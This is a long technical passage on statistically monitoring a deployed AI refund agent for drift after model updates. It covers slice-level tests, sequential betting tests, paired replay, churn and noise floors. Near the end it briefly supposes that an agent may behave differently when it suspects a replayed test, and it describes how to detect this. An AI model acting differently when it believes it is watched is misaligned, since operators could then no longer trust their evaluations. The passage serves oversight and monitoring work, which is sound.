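A thousand slices can each hold 1% of the traffic only if they overlap. If the shop divides its claims into 1,000 separate slices of equal size, each holds 0.1%, and collecting 180 cases in each takes 180,000 decisions. Most of the increase in decisions comes from the smaller slices, and much less from the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps. The auditor computes a p-value for each of $m$ groups (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing were wrong) and sorts them from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most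 $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ groups. If 40 of 1,000 groups show strong evidence, the cutoff rises from 0.00005 to as much as 0.002.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) ran simulations that divided 1,000 cases among 26 groups. When the violating groups exceeded the tolerance by 0.10, two tests using this procedure had average false shares of 3.1% and 0.8%. However, both papers prove their guarantees only for groups that don't overlap. An operator who groups cases by language and again by customer type has overlapping groups, for which Bonferroni is still valid.

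### Combinations of properties

Testing one property at a time can miss a change entirely. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population divided equally by race and gender. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender but rejects every Black woman and every white man, a pattern they call fairness gerrymandering.

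Their measure weights each group's gap by the group's size. For a group $g$ and decisions $D$, where 1 means approval, the classifier passes if

$$\Pr(g)\,\bigl|\Pr(D=1) - \Pr(D=1 \mid g)\bigr| \le \gamma$$

for every group in the collection. With an overall approval rate of 60%, a rate of 40% on the 1% of claims in Portuguese scores 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. A group with 20% of the claims and a gap of one point gets the same score. The weighting reflects how little data small groups provide, but it also means that a limit of $\gamma = 0.01$ would exempt every group with less than 1% of the traffic. Unlike the total, though, the measure doesn't let a gain in one group cancel a loss in another. It describes one moment, so to detect drift an operator would compare a group's rate in the two windows instead.

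With $d$ protected attributes, Kearns and colleagues count $2^d$ groups, so twenty attributes give more than a million. They show that estimating all $2^d$ averages to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ cases, so the data needed grows with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups. Finding the worst group without checking every one is harder than collecting enough data.

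Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a simple rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule predicts perfectly. Suppose an agent approves half of all claims, but only 25% of claims from a group that files a fifth of the total. Guessing "refused" for that group and "approved" for everyone else is then right 60% of the time. So a group with an unusual approval rate provides a rule for predicting decisions, and a rule that predicts decisions from people's attributes identifies a group with an unusual rate.

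Learning theorists have shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can always solve this learning problem, even for rules as simple as "Portuguese and first-time customer", so the same is true of auditing. This limit concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in records of 1,994 U.S. communities, with groups defined by 18 attributes related to race. An operator could similarly train a small model to predict refusals and inspect the groups it identifies.

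Any search for groups that stand out needs a second set of cases to confirm its findings. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define groups after seeing the results, every imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a test for the subgroup whose results differ most between two dates, limited to subgroups above a minimum size that clinicians set beforehand.

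A score is calibrated if, among cases to which a model gives an 80% chance of some outcome, the outcome occurs about 80% of the time. Multicalibration, as defined in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires this to hold approximately within every group in a large collection. The agent's scores would fail this requirement if claims it rates 90% likely to be genuine were genuine 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in Portuguese. Comparing approval rates might not reveal this, and a difference in approval rates could be legitimate if one group sends more invalid claims.

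The 2017 paper proves that multicalibrated predictors exist for any collection of large groups, and that they need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves that learning one with error $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of levels in the quantity predicted. At $k=1$, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for estimating a single average. This bound holds even with few groups, as does a related one in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). Both bounds apply to learning a multicalibrated predictor, so checking an existing one may take less data.

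### Checking every day

The discussion so far assumes a single test, but most operators look at their dashboards every day, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. If each day's test uses fresh claims and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. Retesting all the accumulated data each day makes the results correlated, but repeated testing still raises the chance of a false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) simulates this with an ordinary confidence bound. The error rate stayed within the intended 10% when the bound was checked once, but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

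An operator can divide the significance level among the checks, for instance by halving it each time. At the tenth check, the level is $0.05/2^{10}$, or about 0.00005, as strict as the correction for 1,000 slices. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections considerably reduce statistical power because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid the problem with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that two groups receive different decisions. After each pair of results $Y^0_t$ and $Y^1_t$, one from each group, the wealth becomes

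$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda_t\,(Y^0_t - Y^1_t)\bigr]$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before seeing the pair. If the two groups have the same average, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 then gives

$$\Pr(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the operator raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. If that happened more than once in 20 fair games, a gambler who always stopped there would make a profit on average, which fair bets don't allow. This limit on false alarms covers all times at once, so the operator can check as often as they like.

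To look for drift, the shop could pair old Portuguese claims with new ones, scoring 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. These are different claims, matched at random. With a constant bet of 0.5, the first six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Old claim | New claim | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | 1.5 | 2.25 |
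| 4 | Wrong | Correct | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | 1 | 1.13 |
| 6 | Correct | Wrong | 1.5 | 1.69 |

If accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, 50 pairs will typically include about 13 that favor the old version and 3 that favor the new one. Wealth is then $1.5^{13} \times 0.5^3 \approx 24$, enough for an alarm. With 1,000 slices, wealth has to reach 20,000, which takes roughly 165 pairs. These waiting times are close to the 59 and 180 cases the fixed tests need, partly because this gambler bets only on a decline. With the betting test, however, the operator doesn't have to choose the sample size beforehand and can stop early if the change is larger than expected.

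Chugg and colleagues adjust the bet as results arrive, and prove that the expected wait for a difference of $\Delta$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

If a difference appears later and persists, the wait from that point has the same bound, up to a constant. The test may miss a difference that disappears again. On credit, census and insurance data, the test usually needed fewer cases than repeated permutation tests, which shuffle group labels to see what differences arise by chance. Uncorrected permutation tests were sometimes faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms.

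Podkopaev and Ramdas use a related approach to test instead whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. They raise an alarm when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds an upper bound on the old rate plus the tolerance. The test therefore ignores changes that do little harm. But when conditions keep shifting, their method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so months of good decisions can dilute a recent change and delay the alarm.

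The operator can address this by starting a new test each day and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average time to the first is at least $1/\alpha$ days, or 20 days for $\alpha = 0.05$. An operator who wants an average of at least a year between false alarms would set $\alpha$ to 1/365.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) shows how much restarting can matter. Xu monitored models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early, using Freddie Mac loan records from 1999 to 2025. The tests take the number of early repayments each month as given and examine only which loans were repaid, so a nationwide wave of refinancing doesn't trigger them. For a model frozen at the end of 2015, a test that ran from January 2016 without restarting never raised an alarm, while a version with monthly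 restarts signaled a decline in April 2018. Since the model was frozen, its policy can't have drifted, so the signal concerns its fit to borrowers' behavior. On a live agent, the same alarm could reflect a change in either the agent's policy or its fit to the behavior it predicts.

Restarting also makes it harder to correct for monitoring many slices. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no monitor with a finite average time to its first false alarm can limit the share of false discoveries at every stopping time. If nothing ever changes and the operator stops at the first alarm, every reported change is false, even if the alarm took 10,000 observations to arrive.

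One proposal is to limit the error relative to the expected monitoring time, a measure called error over patience. An operator who accepts a 10% expected share of false discoveries over an expected 100 days would set the limit at 0.001 per day. The methods work for overlapping slices, provided each slice's test remains valid when the operator uses data from all slices to decide when to stop. Evidence of change in several slices can also lower the threshold for detecting change in the others.

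### When the right answers are missing

The shop often lacks the right answers that tests of accuracy need. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true answers with many grades from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

$$\text{error} = \text{judged error}_{\text{unlabeled}} + \bigl(\text{true error} - \text{judged error}\bigr)_{\text{labeled}}$$

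Suppose a judge model finds errors in 8% of the unlabeled claims. On the labeled claims, it finds errors in 9%, but the true rate is 14%. Adding this 5-point shortfall to the unlabeled rate gives an estimate of 8 + (14 − 9) = 13%. The correction removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes the estimate more precise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions. Its average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. Stronger judges led to earlier alarms, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In a test with images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about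 step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about 800, while a method without any labels never raised one.

These gains are modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The correction also applies to the average over all cases, so if the judge makes mistakes on Portuguese claims, a correction based mostly on English ones won't fix the Portuguese estimate. Each slice needs its own true answers, and if the shop labels claims at random, only one label in a hundred will be for a Portuguese claim. Chugg and colleagues' test allows an auditor to sample some groups more heavily and adjust the weights, so the shop could review most Portuguese claims and few English ones.

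Some methods don't need true answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the alarm threshold, and the method worked in experiments on real datasets. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees for such methods depend on assumptions that are hard to check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its own test has low power against some harmful shifts.

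The available answers may also be a biased sample. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decisions whose true outcome is seen only for accepted cases. The refund agent faces a similar problem, so a monitor built on the available answers would miss wrongful refusals unless the shop also reviews a random sample of refused claims. The shop can test approval rates in every slice from the first day because they need no true answers, but a change in those rates may only reflect a change in the claims.

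Complaints are another source of data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) runs a separate sequential test on each group's incoming reports of harm, with a Bonferroni correction, to find groups that report harm unusually often. This could reveal wrongful refusals that no audit would reach, but only in groups whose members complain.

### Small slices, speed and false alarms

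For a slice with share $s$ and a change of size $d$, the number of decisions the operator has to wait for grows roughly as

$$\frac{\log(J/\alpha)}{s\,d^2}$$

where $J$ is the number of slices and $\alpha$ the false-alarm level. Halving the slice doubles the wait, and halving the change quadruples it. Stricter false-alarm limits and more slices cost comparatively little, because they enter through the logarithm.

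For the shop, with 10,000 claims a week and 1,000 overlapping slices, the fixed-test formula gives the smallest slice in which it could detect a change with 80% power:

| Length of each window | 90% to 70% | 90% to 80% | 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.8% of claims | 6% | 21% |
| 4 weeks | 0.45% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| 26 weeks | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.8% |

The table assumes the shop knows the right answer for every claim. If it learns the answer for only a random 5%, each slice has to be twenty times as large to detect the same fall. With four-week windows, a 20-point fall would then be detectable only in slices with at least 9% of the claims, and a 10-point fall only in slices with at least 30%. A 5-point fall would be undetectable at this power even if it affected every claim, because the shop would have 2,000 answers per window and the test needs about 2,090.

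## Replaying the same cases through the old and new versions

All of these tests compare one batch of claims with a different batch, so ordinary variation between claims can hide a change in the agent. An operator who stores old claims can avoid this by running both versions on the same claims and comparing the results case by case, which is called paired replay. Because the claims and their right answers stay fixed, any difference must come from the agent, the way the operator scores its decisions, or chance, rather than from a shift in the input mix or a change in the rules.

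### Counting the cases that change

Suppose the shop replays 1,000 stored claims for which an auditor has already established the right decision.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%, while churn is (40 + 45) / 1,000, or 8.5%. That is well below the roughly 20% churn possible when accuracy stays at 90%, but 40 customers whom the old version treated correctly would now get the wrong decision.

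Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide the negative flips by all cases, which gives 40 / 1,000 = 4.0% and shows how common new errors are. Others divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 40 / 900 = 4.4% and shows the risk to a customer who used to get the right decision.

Negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, can be counted as a share of the old model's correct answers or of all questions. The two rates differ more when the old model was weak. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They counted 277 negative flips, which is 29.1% of the 951 questions Llama 3 got right but 9.2% of all the questions. Accuracy fell by just 0.6 points, so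 about 260 questions must have gone from wrong to right.

To judge whether a net change is more than chance, statisticians use a test that McNemar published in 1947. Cases on which both versions are right, or both wrong, carry no information about which version is more accurate. If the two are equally accurate, each remaining case is as likely to have flipped one way as the other, like a tossed coin. With $b$ negative flips and $c$ flips from wrong to right, the test statistic is

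$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The refund table gives 25 / 85, or about 0.3, so there is no evidence that accuracy changed. If 60 claims had gone wrong and 30 had gone right, the statistic would have been 10.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of cases an operator needs. When the two versions are about equally accurate, the variance of the net change is roughly the churn divided by the number of cases, so versions that mostly agree are easy to compare. Detecting a fall of 0.2 points in the total took about 356,000 claims in each window when the claims differed. With paired replay and churn of 1.5%, it takes

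$$(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.015}{0.002^2} \approx 29{,}400$$

stored claims. The shop also needs the right answer only where the two versions disagree, because the other claims don't affect the difference. In this case that means auditing about 440 claims.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The term "negative flip" comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of photo software that makes fewer mistakes after an update but mislabels pictures it used to get right. The paper compares two networks that were identical except for their random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Retraining alone can therefore change this many results, even if the new version has no flaw.

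Developers can reduce negative flips, the cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one got right, negative flips fell from 6.4% to about 2.4% of all images. The error rate barely changed, from 30.3% to 30.5%.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in compressed language models, which use fewer bits per number to save memory and computing time. Across six compression methods and seven tests, accuracy stayed within two points of the original. But up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, and the share was negligible for only one method.

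Dutta and colleagues explain that compression repairs about as many answers as it spoils because a model prefers its wrong answers less firmly than its right ones. Without that difference, a random disturbance ought to spoil more answers than it repairs. On one test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave its chosen option a probability 76 percentage points above the runner-up when it was right, and 43 points above when it was wrong. Compression therefore changed wrong answers more often. In one case, it changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, at least a third or so of the changed wrong answers become right. If a refund agent can only approve or refuse, every changed wrong decision becomes right.

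### Identical scores in the public record

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how common this is by collecting 1,707 public comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy, in either direction, was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but 128 of these had churn, and half of the 145 had churn of 7.2% or more.

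The most extreme of these comparisons used 198 high-school geography questions. Both versions got 42.9% right, but the compressed model missed 34 questions (17.17%) that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered another 34 that the original had missed. Because these two counts are equal, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1.0. That is the correct result for accuracy, which hadn't changed, but an operator who relied on the test to find behavioral drift would miss that about a third of the results were different.

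Singh warns that equal counts arise more easily in small tests and that this model belongs to an older, noisier group, so 34% is not typical. Volunteers compressed the models in that group around 2023, and their median churn was 13.7%. Median churn was 4.8% in a newer, better-compressed group from one vendor. Accuracy changes shrank by the same factor, so churn was about five times the net change in both groups, and the average concealed it to the same degree.

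The collection is not a random sample, and it compares compressed models with their originals rather than successive releases. It is still relevant to operators because a provider can compress a model without announcing it.

### Showing that two versions are equivalent

Before accepting an update, the shop may want evidence that accuracy has stayed about the same. A test that finds no difference doesn't provide this. In an equivalence test, the operator first sets a margin $m$, the largest change in accuracy that wouldn't matter. The two versions pass only if the 90% confidence interval for the net change lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. For the refund table, the interval runs from about −1 to +2 points, so the versions pass with a margin of three points but not with a margin of one.

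Singh gives a formula for the number of cases needed, where $p_d$ is the churn:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

The number of cases needed depends on how often the versions disagree, and not directly on how hard the questions are. In Singh's main example, two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, each reduced the weights of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 bits. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, the two compressed models averaged 74.28% and 73.70%. The higher-scoring model alone was right in 9.12% of cases and the other alone in 8.54%, for a total churn of 17.66%. With that churn and a margin of two points, the formula gives 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as the test contained.

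Singh intends this number to give 80% power when the two versions are equally accurate, but it gives only 60%. The observed difference can fall too far from zero in either direction, and the formula allows a 20% chance of each. Allowing 10% for each instead replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement to about 3,780 problems. If the versions' true accuracies differ slightly, the operator needs even more.

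The same experiment shows that a small gap can mean little. Both compression methods use a sample of text to adjust the model, and Singh repeated the comparison with five different samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method was more accurate depended on the sample.

Customers usually can't run these checks from what developers publish. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original. None came with a margin declared in advance or with individual results for the tests it relied on.

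Like McNemar's test, an equivalence test on accuracy can miss changes that cancel out, because both tests assess only the net change. With enough questions, a model that changed 17% of its answers from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right would pass at any margin. Singh therefore recommends reporting churn alongside the net change, and an operator looking for behavioral drift would need the churn figure anyway.

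### Keeping the scoring fixed

A change in scoring software can look like drift in the model. Singh scored the same answers from a small Qwen model with two filters that extract the final number from the text. The stricter filter rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. Changing the filter moved accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566.

In a follow-up on 200 problems, switching to the stricter filter changed 91 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Singh also varied the prompt's format and number of worked examples. Together, these settings and the filter caused 0.84 to 1.59 times as much churn as compression did. The study covers a single small model, but it shows why the shop should score both versions with the same software. If a judge model does the grading, its version and instructions should be the same for both sets of decisions.

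### The noise floor

Even with fixed scoring, two runs of the same version can disagree. The operator needs to know how often this happens, a rate called the noise floor. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 25,282 questions. They set the model to choose its most probable words, which in theory makes it fully repeatable, then reran the same command and tried various technical changes.

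| Change to the model or its setup | Churn | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| Older type of processor | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| Model compressed to 8 bits | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| Only the attention step and its memory in 8 bits | 9.03% | −0.79 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 12.63% | −1.73 |

The factors in the upper three rows can change an agent's output, although in theory they should make no difference. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different sums, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied. Not every system behaves this way. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) changed the batch size and order of 2,294 cases for a small model that picks among named options, and no decision changed.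 Operators should therefore measure the noise floor of their own agent.

The two 8-bit rows have almost the same churn, but accuracy fell in only one of them. Kübler and colleagues conclude that churn is a poor indicator of degradation and recommend a one-sided McNemar test, which tests only for a decline. Dutta and colleagues argue that churn matters even without a loss of accuracy, because the compressed model behaves differently for its users. These positions are compatible if the operator uses churn to detect a change in behavior and McNemar's test to detect a loss of accuracy. Churn well above the noise floor is evidence that the decision policy changed, as it did in both 8-bit versions. The operator can then use McNemar's test to check whether the change made the agent less accurate overall.

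With enough questions, the test can detect small losses. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a fall of 0.61 points over 20,282 questions gave a p-value of about 0.00001. Kübler and colleagues also report detecting a fall of 0.29 points, but that evidence is much weaker. Their three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They flagged a model if any version gave a p-value below 0.05, a rule that could in theory raise a false alarm up to 15% of the time.

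To save computing time, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions whose result never varied. This cut one large test nearly in half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed versions caused. The method suits small disturbances such as compression but is risky for finding drift. If an agent had always approved a certain kind of valid claim and an update made it refuse them all, the shortened test would miss the change because it would contain none of those claims.

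### Running each case several times

The noise floor is much higher for agents that choose their words partly at random. If the refund agent approves a particular claim 80% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it 32% of the time. The operator can run each version several times on each claim and compare the two approval rates for that claim.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this for two updates, from Llama 3 to 3.1 and from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. The models answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each, with 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. For a question that the old version answers correctly in a share $p_1$ of runs and the new version in a share $p_2$, the index is

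$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the standard error of the difference. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change.

By this measure, the results changed on 21% of the questions for Llama 3.1 and 28% for Qwen 3, though overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 2.8 points. Each model got worse in one subject, physics for Llama and law for Qwen, and better in the other three. A customer who used Qwen only for legal questions would have seen accuracy fall even though the overall average rose.

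Cacioli also compared the Llama results with a single run of each version. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 (25%) of those as unchanged. They also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. One run of each version can't show that a claim's chance of approval has fallen from 95% to 80% if the agent happens to approve it both times.

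These percentages depend on the index, which is too lenient for some questions. It uses the same standard error for every question, and that error is small because most questions had nearly the same result in every run. A difference of two correct answers in ten therefore counts as reliable. But if a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed.

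To check whether the changes could be due to chance, Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random. For Qwen, 306 questions improved and 254 deteriorated. The chance limit was 299 for each, so the deterioration did not exceed chance. However, tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes would give almost exactly the same limit. If the shuffle worked that way, it could show whether improvements outnumbered deteriorations, as McNemar's test does, but not whether performance on individual questions had changed at all.

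The size of the changes is better evidence. For half of the 560 Qwen questions, the results differed between versions by at least nine answers out of ten, which random variation would almost never cause. Changes this large are less surprising between two generations of a model than after a minor update.

The Llama result is harder to interpret because the published counts conflict. The percentages for all 2,000 questions imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, while the analysis of a subset of the same questions lists 321 and 270. Only the subset's counts exceed the chance limit of 229.

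Cacioli recommends at least three runs per question. That may be enough to estimate churn over many cases, but it gives little information about any single one. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, three runs of each would still show a switch from all wrong to all right, or the reverse, 3% of the time by chance. The shop would need about 70 runs of each version to detect, with 80% power, a fall in one claim's approval rate from 95% to 80%. It makes more sense to spread a few runs over many claims, then repeat only the ones that appear to have changed.

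### Predicting which cases will flip

Replaying every case is expensive, so an operator might want to identify the likely negative flips in advance. Sheng and Lu looked for a measure that could do this, testing five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some measures used only one version, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by the probability each assigned to the same text.

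Each measure's score is how often it rated a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that had not flipped. Guessing would score 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence scored 82% to 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly, but identifying those questions requires knowing the right answers. Across all questions, it scored 59% to 63%, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

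Comparisons between the two versions often worked better for programming and harder mathematics, but no measure was best across all tasks and updates. Combining several measures rarely helped. Some of the programming results are based on as few as 10 negative flips, so they could easily change in a larger test.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. Choosing 10% of cases at random would catch about 10% of the negative flips.

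| Update | Task | Flips caught using the new model's confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Accuracy change when comparing versions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | School mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Programming functions | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 |

Catching flips doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, because the old version gets some of the returned cases wrong that the new one would have got right. The clear gain in the last row comes from a test with only 17 negative flips, and Sheng and Lu chose the measures after seeing the results. Comparing versions also requires running both models on the case, and an operator who can do that could simply compare their decisions. Some of the measures need internal data that closed models don't provide. Confidence can't replace a replay, but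 it may still help decide which claims an employee should review first.

### What a replay can miss

A replay covers only the stored claims, which gradually stop resembling current ones. Khan and Tiwari provide indirect evidence of how much this could matter. They counted how many of a model's decisions changed after compression, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Reducing the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of decisions on cases like those in the model's training, but 21.4% on questions from public tests. For a much milder compression, the figures were 0.2% and 2.2%.

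The public questions were probably less familiar to this model than next year's claims would be to a refund agent, and most of the familiar cases were synthetic. Still, the direction of the difference suggests that churn on familiar cases can understate churn on new ones. The shop can add a random sample of recent claims each month and keep some older ones for continuity. It should include claims that the old version got wrong, because on claims the old version got right, the new version can only match it or do worse.

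Replaying cases also requires access to both versions, but a provider may withdraw the old model, or replace it under the same name, before the shop has saved anything. To prepare, the shop can run each stored claim several times while the old version still works and keep the decisions. It can later compare the new version's decisions with that record, using the variation between the repeated runs as the noise floor. The shop also needs to save the prompt, the return rules and the replies from tools such as the order lookup. Otherwise, a difference in decisions may come from updated records rather than the new version. Tasks with many steps are harder to replay.

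Scoring decisions only as right or wrong also hides changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left these changes out, and note that including them would have raised their counts by 19% to 43% on three of the tests. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that such changes matter because people learn to work around a model's familiar mistakes. They propose a wider measure that counts every case where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one.

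Changes between two acceptable answers can also matter. Suppose the shop's rules allow the agent either to pay a small claim at once or to ask for a photograph first. If an update makes it ask every Portuguese-speaking customer for a photograph, accuracy and churn stay the same, but those customers wait longer. A table of the decisions, with a row for each old action and a column for each new one, would show the change.

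Finally, an agent may decide differently if it suspects a test, and a replayed claim may raise suspicion because it contains old dates or an order number that no longer exists, or because the payment tool is switched off. The shop can check for this by replaying last week's claims through the version that handled them live. If the replayed decisions differ from the live ones by more than the noise floor, the replay does not faithfully reproduce the agent's normal work. The cause could be the agent's suspicion or a missing record, and the shop would need to investigate before relying on the comparison between the old and new versions.

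## Planting a change in one group to see which monitors find it

A paired replay doesn't show whether a monitor on live traffic would have raised an alarm. To measure that, researchers change one slice of a dataset and feed the whole dataset to the monitor in batches, as if it were arriving over time. They know which runs contain a change, so they can count missed changes and false alarms.

### Monitors that use only the total

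Many common drift detectors follow a single stream of right and wrong decisions. One of the best known, the Drift Detection Method or DDM, tracks the overall error rate $p$ and its standard deviation $s$, and remembers the lowest levels so far. It raises an alarm when

$$p + s \ge p_{\min} + 3\,s_{\min}$$

Suppose the refund agent has made 10,000 decisions and 10% were wrong, so the error rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. DDM then raises an alarm when $p + s$ reaches 10.9%. The earlier fall from 90% to 70% accuracy on Portuguese claims would raise the overall error rate only to 10.2%, so DDM would normally not raise an alarm, however long the fault lasted. ADWIN, another common detector, compares older and newer results within a recent window, but it also uses only the overall error rate.

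In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested how large a slice has to be before such detectors respond. They generated artificial loan applications with nine attributes, such as age and salary, and a rule for which ones to approve. A simple model learned the rule from 10,000 applications and then received 200 batches of 1,000. In half of the runs, the rule gradually changed for only one randomly chosen slice. The slices ranged from 1% to 100% of applications, with 100 runs for each size.

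DDM and three related detectors were nearly perfect when the slice held at least about 10% of the applications, but none was satisfactory on smaller slices. False alarms were about equally common at every slice size, so the detectors did worse on small slices because they missed changes. In one example, accuracy fell to zero in a slice with 2% of the applications, while overall accuracy fell by only about two points. The researchers had also tuned each detector on this dataset, which an operator can't do without knowing what change to expect.

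### How DriftInspector checks every slice

The same group then built DriftInspector, a monitor that tests each slice separately (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*). A slice is any combination of recorded values, such as "Portuguese, first-time customer". DriftInspector lists every slice that covers at least a minimum share of the training data, which was 1% in the main experiments. A case usually belongs to many slices.

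The next step is to work out which cases belong to which slices. DriftInspector stores the answer in a membership matrix $M$, with a row for each case, a column for each slice, and a 1 wherever the case belongs to the slice. It computes the matrix as

$$M = \lfloor P\,G^{\top} \rfloor$$

where $P$ records the values each case has and $G$ the values that define each slice. In a slice defined by two values, each value counts for one half. A Portuguese claim from a first-time customer therefore scores 1, while one from a returning customer scores ½, which the formula rounds down to 0. Multiplying $M$ by the list of correct decisions then gives the number of correct decisions in every slice at once. This was at least 100 times faster than running any of the other detectors on each slice separately.

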